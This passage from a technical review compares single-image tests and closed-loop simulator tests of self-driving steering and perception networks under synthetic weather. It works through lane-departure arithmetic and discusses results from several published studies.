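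## From a wrong output on one image to a crash

Most tests with synthetic weather check only whether an output is wrong. Whether a wrong output would cause a crash depends on the error's direction, how long it lasts and whether later outputs correct it.

### How far a steering error moves the car

Consider a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. It is 1.8 m wide in a lane of 3.5 m, which leaves 0.85 m on each side. Its wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, is 2.7 m. When the front wheels point away from straight ahead by an angle δ, the car's heading changes at a rate, in radians per second, of

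turning rate = (speed / wheelbase) × tan δ

Suppose the network steers 2° too far to the right for one 0.05 s frame. The car's heading changes by (20 / 2.7) × tan 2° × 0.05 = 0.013 radians, or about 0.7°. If the next outputs restore the heading within half a second, the car moves sideways by at most 20 × 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.13 m and stays well inside its lane.

Now suppose the network steers only 1° too far to the right, but does so on every frame. The car follows a curve, and its sideways movement after t seconds is

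½ × (20² / 2.7) × tan 1° × t² = 1.29 × t² metres

It reaches 0.85 m after about 0.8 s, or 16 frames. A single-image test with a tolerance of 1.5° reports the harmless 2° error but passes every frame of the 1° error that takes the car out of its lane.

This calculation assumes that the network makes the same error however far the car drifts. If the network responded to the drift and steered back in time, the car would stay in its lane. A recording can't show which would happen, because a human driver kept the camera near the middle of the lane. The network never receives an image from where its own steering would have taken the car.

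### The same scenarios tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often large steering errors and lane departures occur together. They connected two Udacity networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, to the simulator PreScan, generated 50 random scenarios and tested each one in two ways. In the single-image test, the network's outputs had no effect on the car, which followed the road correctly, and the simulator calculated the right steering angle from the shape of the road. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car.

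In their 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios. Each scenario combined 32 settings, such as road shape, speed, buildings and weather, and together the scenarios covered every pair of values. The weather values included rain and snow, but the published counts pool all weather conditions.

The researchers scored the single-image test by the average size of the steering error over the whole scenario, and passed a network if this was below 2.5°. They scored the closed-loop test by the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, and passed a network if this was below about 1 m. This limit was stricter than the 1.5 m at which they considered the car to have left its lane.

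| Result in 90 scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed on images, strayed when driving | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed on images, stayed within the limit when driving | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In the smaller study, they disagreed in 44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the network passed the image test but strayed in the driving test.

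Across the three networks, the car strayed in 224 of the 270 drives, and the single-image test had passed 150 of those 224 (67%). In one scenario, every steering error was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre because the errors accumulated.

The car strayed past the limit in 74 of the 76 scenarios with a large average prediction error. In the other two, it came within a few centimetres of the limit, and the researchers found that it would have strayed further on a longer road. They conclude that large prediction errors always led to severe safety violations.

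That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the networks steered the car too far from the centre in 83% of all drives. About 63 of the 76 would therefore have ended that way even if steering errors and straying were unrelated. A pass on images was not very reassuring either, since 77% of the scenarios that passed still ended with the car too far from the centre.

The conclusion also applies only to errors that are large when averaged over a whole drive. DeepTest and DeepRoad counted inconsistencies frame by frame, and a single bad frame like the 2° error above would hardly change the average. The thousands of inconsistencies in those studies may include many that a moving car would have corrected at once.

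### A lenient limit for steering errors

The single-image test may have missed so many violations partly because its 2.5° limit was too generous. The researchers chose 2.5° as the steering error that would carry a car 1 m off centre in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. The car travels 22.5 m in that time and would end up about 1 m to the side if it drove in a straight line 2.5° off course.

But front wheels held at the wrong angle make a car follow a curve. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, an error of 2.5° would put the car about 4 m to the side after 2.7 s, and an error of about 0.6° would put it 1 m to the side. If the networks output front-wheel angles, a limit that matched the closed-loop test would have been roughly a quarter of the one used. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25° changed the counts but still left many disagreements, and that the single-image test was still the more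 optimistic. They did not report results for a limit as low as 0.6°.

A stricter limit would still ignore the direction of the errors. Errors of 1° that alternate between left and right have the same average size as errors of 1° that always point right, but the alternating errors largely cancel out on the road.

### Attempts to predict when the tests agree

A scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate, so the researchers also looked for conditions in which the single-image test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used a rule-learning program to find settings in which the two tests usually agreed.

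The best rule for predicting when the tests would agree covered Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, and it held in only 71% of those scenarios. For Komanda, the tests agreed in 59% of rainy scenarios without buildings. The strongest rule overall predicted disagreement, which occurred in 95% of scenarios for Autumn on curved roads. The rules also differed between networks, so a tester could not apply them to a new one.

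Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that single-image results can't reduce the number of simulated drives. Their counts suggest, however, that a tester who only wants to know whether a network fails could skip the drives for which it already failed on single images. In the 90-scenario experiment, this would have saved 76 of 270 drives and given the wrong answer twice.

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found only a weak link between a network's prediction errors and how well it drives. *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* summarises their work as showing that two networks with similar prediction errors may differ substantially in driving performance. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, the link became stronger when the test images included views from cameras facing 30° to the left and right. Those views resemble what a car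 would see after turning off course, and an ordinary forward-facing recording lacks them.

### Simulated images and a physical car

PreScan supplied the images for both tests, so the results would mean little if the networks reacted to its graphics instead of the road. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them to stretches of the Udacity video with similar steering angles. They then compared each network's average error on the simulated and real images.

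The errors differed by an average of 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. The researchers accepted any difference up to 2.5° as consistent and concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute. That limit is loose for Chauffeur, whose average error on the real test video was 1.4°. Even so, about a third of its comparisons exceeded the limit, and in all of those it did worse on the simulated images. Some of its failures in the main experiment may therefore come from the graphics.

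In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison, reconsidered several of its assumptions and added a physical radio-controlled car. They agree that networks can respond to simulated images much as they do to real ones, but only if a neural network first translates the simulated images to look more real. Chauffeur's larger errors on PreScan images suggest why this translation matters.

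Lambertenghi, Stocco and colleagues describe the Donkey Car, a self-driving model car used in this physical testing, as one-sixteenth the size of a real car. It has a real camera, motor and steering delay, but it can't reproduce the weight and speed of a car on a motorway. They cite the replication and both studies by Ul Haq and colleagues as evidence that tests of perception alone don't adequately reveal failures of the whole system.

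Agreement between the two kinds of test should also depend on which images are scored. An error that appears only in the last second before the car leaves its lane has little effect on an average over a long drive. Scoring only those frames might reveal the fault on still images, but the tester would first need a drive to show where the car failed.

### Snow that affected driving but not segmentation

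Lambertenghi and colleagues built PerturbationDrive, a software library that can alter stored images or the camera images in a running simulator. They collected 38 kinds of change from earlier research and kept 32, each at five strengths.

They excluded rotation, shearing and mirrored reflection because these can leave even a person unable to tell how to steer. They also excluded image generators, because CycleGAN depends on input that resembles its training images and style transfer produced exaggerated colours and textures. For segmentation, they also left out scaling and shifting, since the labels would have had to move with the pixels.

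They tested SegFormer, a segmentation network, on stored images from a computer-generated copy of KITTI scenes. They tested DAVE-2, which controls steering and speed, by letting it drive in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. For each change, they ran 50 drives per simulator, covering ten roads at five strengths. The table gives averages over the five strengths.

| Change to the image | Segmentation overlap (0 to 1) | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
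|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Frosted glass | 0.62 | 70% | 94% |
| Scattered bright and dark dots | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

The snow filter hardly changed the average segmentation score, though its strongest setting lowered the score to 0.56. In the Udacity simulator, the same filter caused the car to leave the road in 35 of 50 drives. The scattered dots damaged segmentation badly but caused only two failed drives in Udacity and none in Donkey Car.

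The two tasks used different networks, images and outputs, so these results don't prove that single-image tests miss the danger of snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not report DAVE-2's steering errors on still images with snow, and those errors might have been large. The results do show that a filter's effect on one network is a poor guide to its effect on another, which is a separate problem from the gap between single-image tests and driving tests.

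The two simulators also gave sharply different results in snow, as simulators did in the collision searches. Here the researchers had trained a separate version of DAVE-2 for each simulator. The cars also move differently, because Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car calculates the car's position directly from the commands. The 66-point difference in snow may come from the networks, the cars or the scenery.

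One of the remaining changes, shifting the whole picture, also raises doubts about the failure counts. When the library applied this shift, DAVE-2 succeeded in only 20% of Udacity drives, the lowest rate for any change. If the shift is sideways, the lane appears in the wrong place, and a network that responds sensibly by steering towards the middle of the lane in the picture may leave the real one.

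### Retraining and the simulator's own weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on altered images and tested them in weather produced by a graphics engine, which was not part of that training.

| Condition | Segmentation before | Segmentation after | Successful drives before | Successful drives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
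| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | – | – | 35% | 78% |

The clear-weather success rate is lower than before because these test roads were harder. The gains in bad weather are large, and the researchers did not retrain and test with the same weather program, which would have been circular. But part of the improvement probably comes from extra training. DAVE-2 also trained on two new roads, and both networks improved in clear weather. Retraining them on the same number of unaltered images would have shown how much the alterations contributed.

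The paper's largest reported gain, 80 percentage points in dark, overcast conditions, probably comes from a misprint. The table gives a 5% success rate before retraining but only seven failures. Judging by the other rows, seven failures would mean a 50% success rate, and the gain would be 35 points. Retraining made the steering less smooth in most conditions. In clear weather, side-to-side jitter rose from 2.32% to 5.20%.

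### Generated conditions in a running simulator

Baresi and colleagues use image generators in closed-loop testing. The simulator still calculates where the car goes, but a generator changes the conditions in each camera image before the network receives it.

The team compared three ways of editing the images with diffusion models:

- Instruction editing can change the whole image, including the road.
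- Inpainting leaves the road untouched, because the simulator knows exactly which pixels belong to it.
- Inpainting with refinement goes on to rework the whole image, including the road, to make the two parts fit together. A map of the original edges guides the model.

Inpainting is the method least likely to change the correct steering angle, because it leaves the road untouched. This also limits the weather it can show realistically. If a dust storm is painted around the road, the asphalt and lane markings stay clear, although a real storm would put dust between them and the camera.

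The program that compares road outlines, described earlier, checks each generated image. If the road has changed too much, the generator makes another. The check rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of those from plain inpainting.

Diffusion models are too slow to use at every step of a drive. They took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which lengthened a drive of 2,000 steps from 16 minutes to between 53 and 77 minutes. They could also generate a different landscape in each frame. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by training CycleGAN to imitate the diffusion model, using 2,000 pairs of original and edited images for each condition and editing method. CycleGAN took only 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened the drive by less than 2%.

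The researchers ran four steering networks in nine conditions with each editing method, for a total of 108 drives. They grouped the conditions by how much the images differed from the networks' training images. They counted a collision or a departure from the lane as a failure.

| Editing method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
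| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The 600 failures are about 20 times the 31 found with the simulator's built-in conditions. Both figures are totals rather than failures per drive, so the number of drives may explain part of the difference.

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, the method that viewers found least realistic and that most often changed the road. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these images may have misled the networks even after passing the check. The 189 failures from the other two methods are better evidence of weaknesses in the networks.

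These drives also give little direct evidence about fog, rain or snow, which were not among the nine conditions. However, retraining the networks on the generated images reduced failures in the simulator's own weather by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog.

The team also tested InterFuser, a complete driving system with three cameras and a laser scanner, in the simulator CARLA. In ten city scenarios with the original images, InterFuser had no collisions and ran no red lights. With generated conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles.

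The check for these scenarios also covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights, but it compares only outlines. It would not detect whether CycleGAN had changed a red light to green or blurred its colour, so someone would need to inspect the images before attributing the errors at red lights to InterFuser. The generated weather also did not alter the laser scanner's readings, which real dust or fog could degrade.

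### Errors inside a modular system

In a modular system, the programs that use an object detector's boxes to predict traffic, plan a path and control the car can each correct an error or make it worse.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tried to predict collisions from the messages between these programs. They ran Baidu's Apollo in CARLA and trained a monitor to predict whether the car would collide within three seconds. At a setting meant to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames, the monitor recognised 47% of the dangerous frames when other cars cut in on a motorway and 76% at an intersection.

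The researchers also trained a version of the monitor that used only the detected obstacles. It ranked a random dangerous frame above a random safe one 83% of the time on the motorway and 96% at the intersection, compared with 87% and 97% for the full monitor. Perception messages therefore contain much of the information needed to foresee a crash. But they mainly describe where the other cars are, and the experiment varied traffic, not weather. The experiment also didn't measure how often a missed car leads to a collision.

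All of these closed-loop results depend on simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys research on the differences between simulated and real driving.

### What tests on still images do well

A tester who adds artificial weather to a photograph starts from a real scene, with the textures, dirt and lighting that a camera recorded. In a simulator, the scene is artificial too, and Chauffeur's larger errors in PreScan show that this can affect a network's output.

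Speed is the clearest advantage of testing on single images. DAVE-2 needed 1.2 milliseconds per image in the tests by Baresi and colleagues. At that speed, it would process all 5,614 images in the Udacity test recording in about 7 seconds, not counting the time to load them or add weather. One scenario in the PreScan simulator could take half an hour.

Single-image tests can also use weather renderers that are detailed but slow. The rain renderer by Tremblay and colleagues takes about two minutes per image on one processor core. This is acceptable for a few hundred photographs, but rendering the 2,000 steps of one simulated drive would take about 67 hours.

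For systems that only warn the driver, Ul Haq and colleagues expect tests on images to give results similar to those from a drive, because the network's outputs don't steer the car and its errors can't accumulate. The tester still has to decide how late a warning can come before it is useless.

Finally, a single-image test makes it easier to trace a fault to one component. If the tester changes only the fog and an object detector loses a pedestrian, the planning and control software can't be responsible. A lane departure in a simulator can have several causes, including the test equipment. For example, Lambertenghi and colleagues had to drop an effect called zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, while their faster simulator produced a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The car would have been steering by outdated pictures, and nobody could have told whether the blur or the delay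 had caused a failure.
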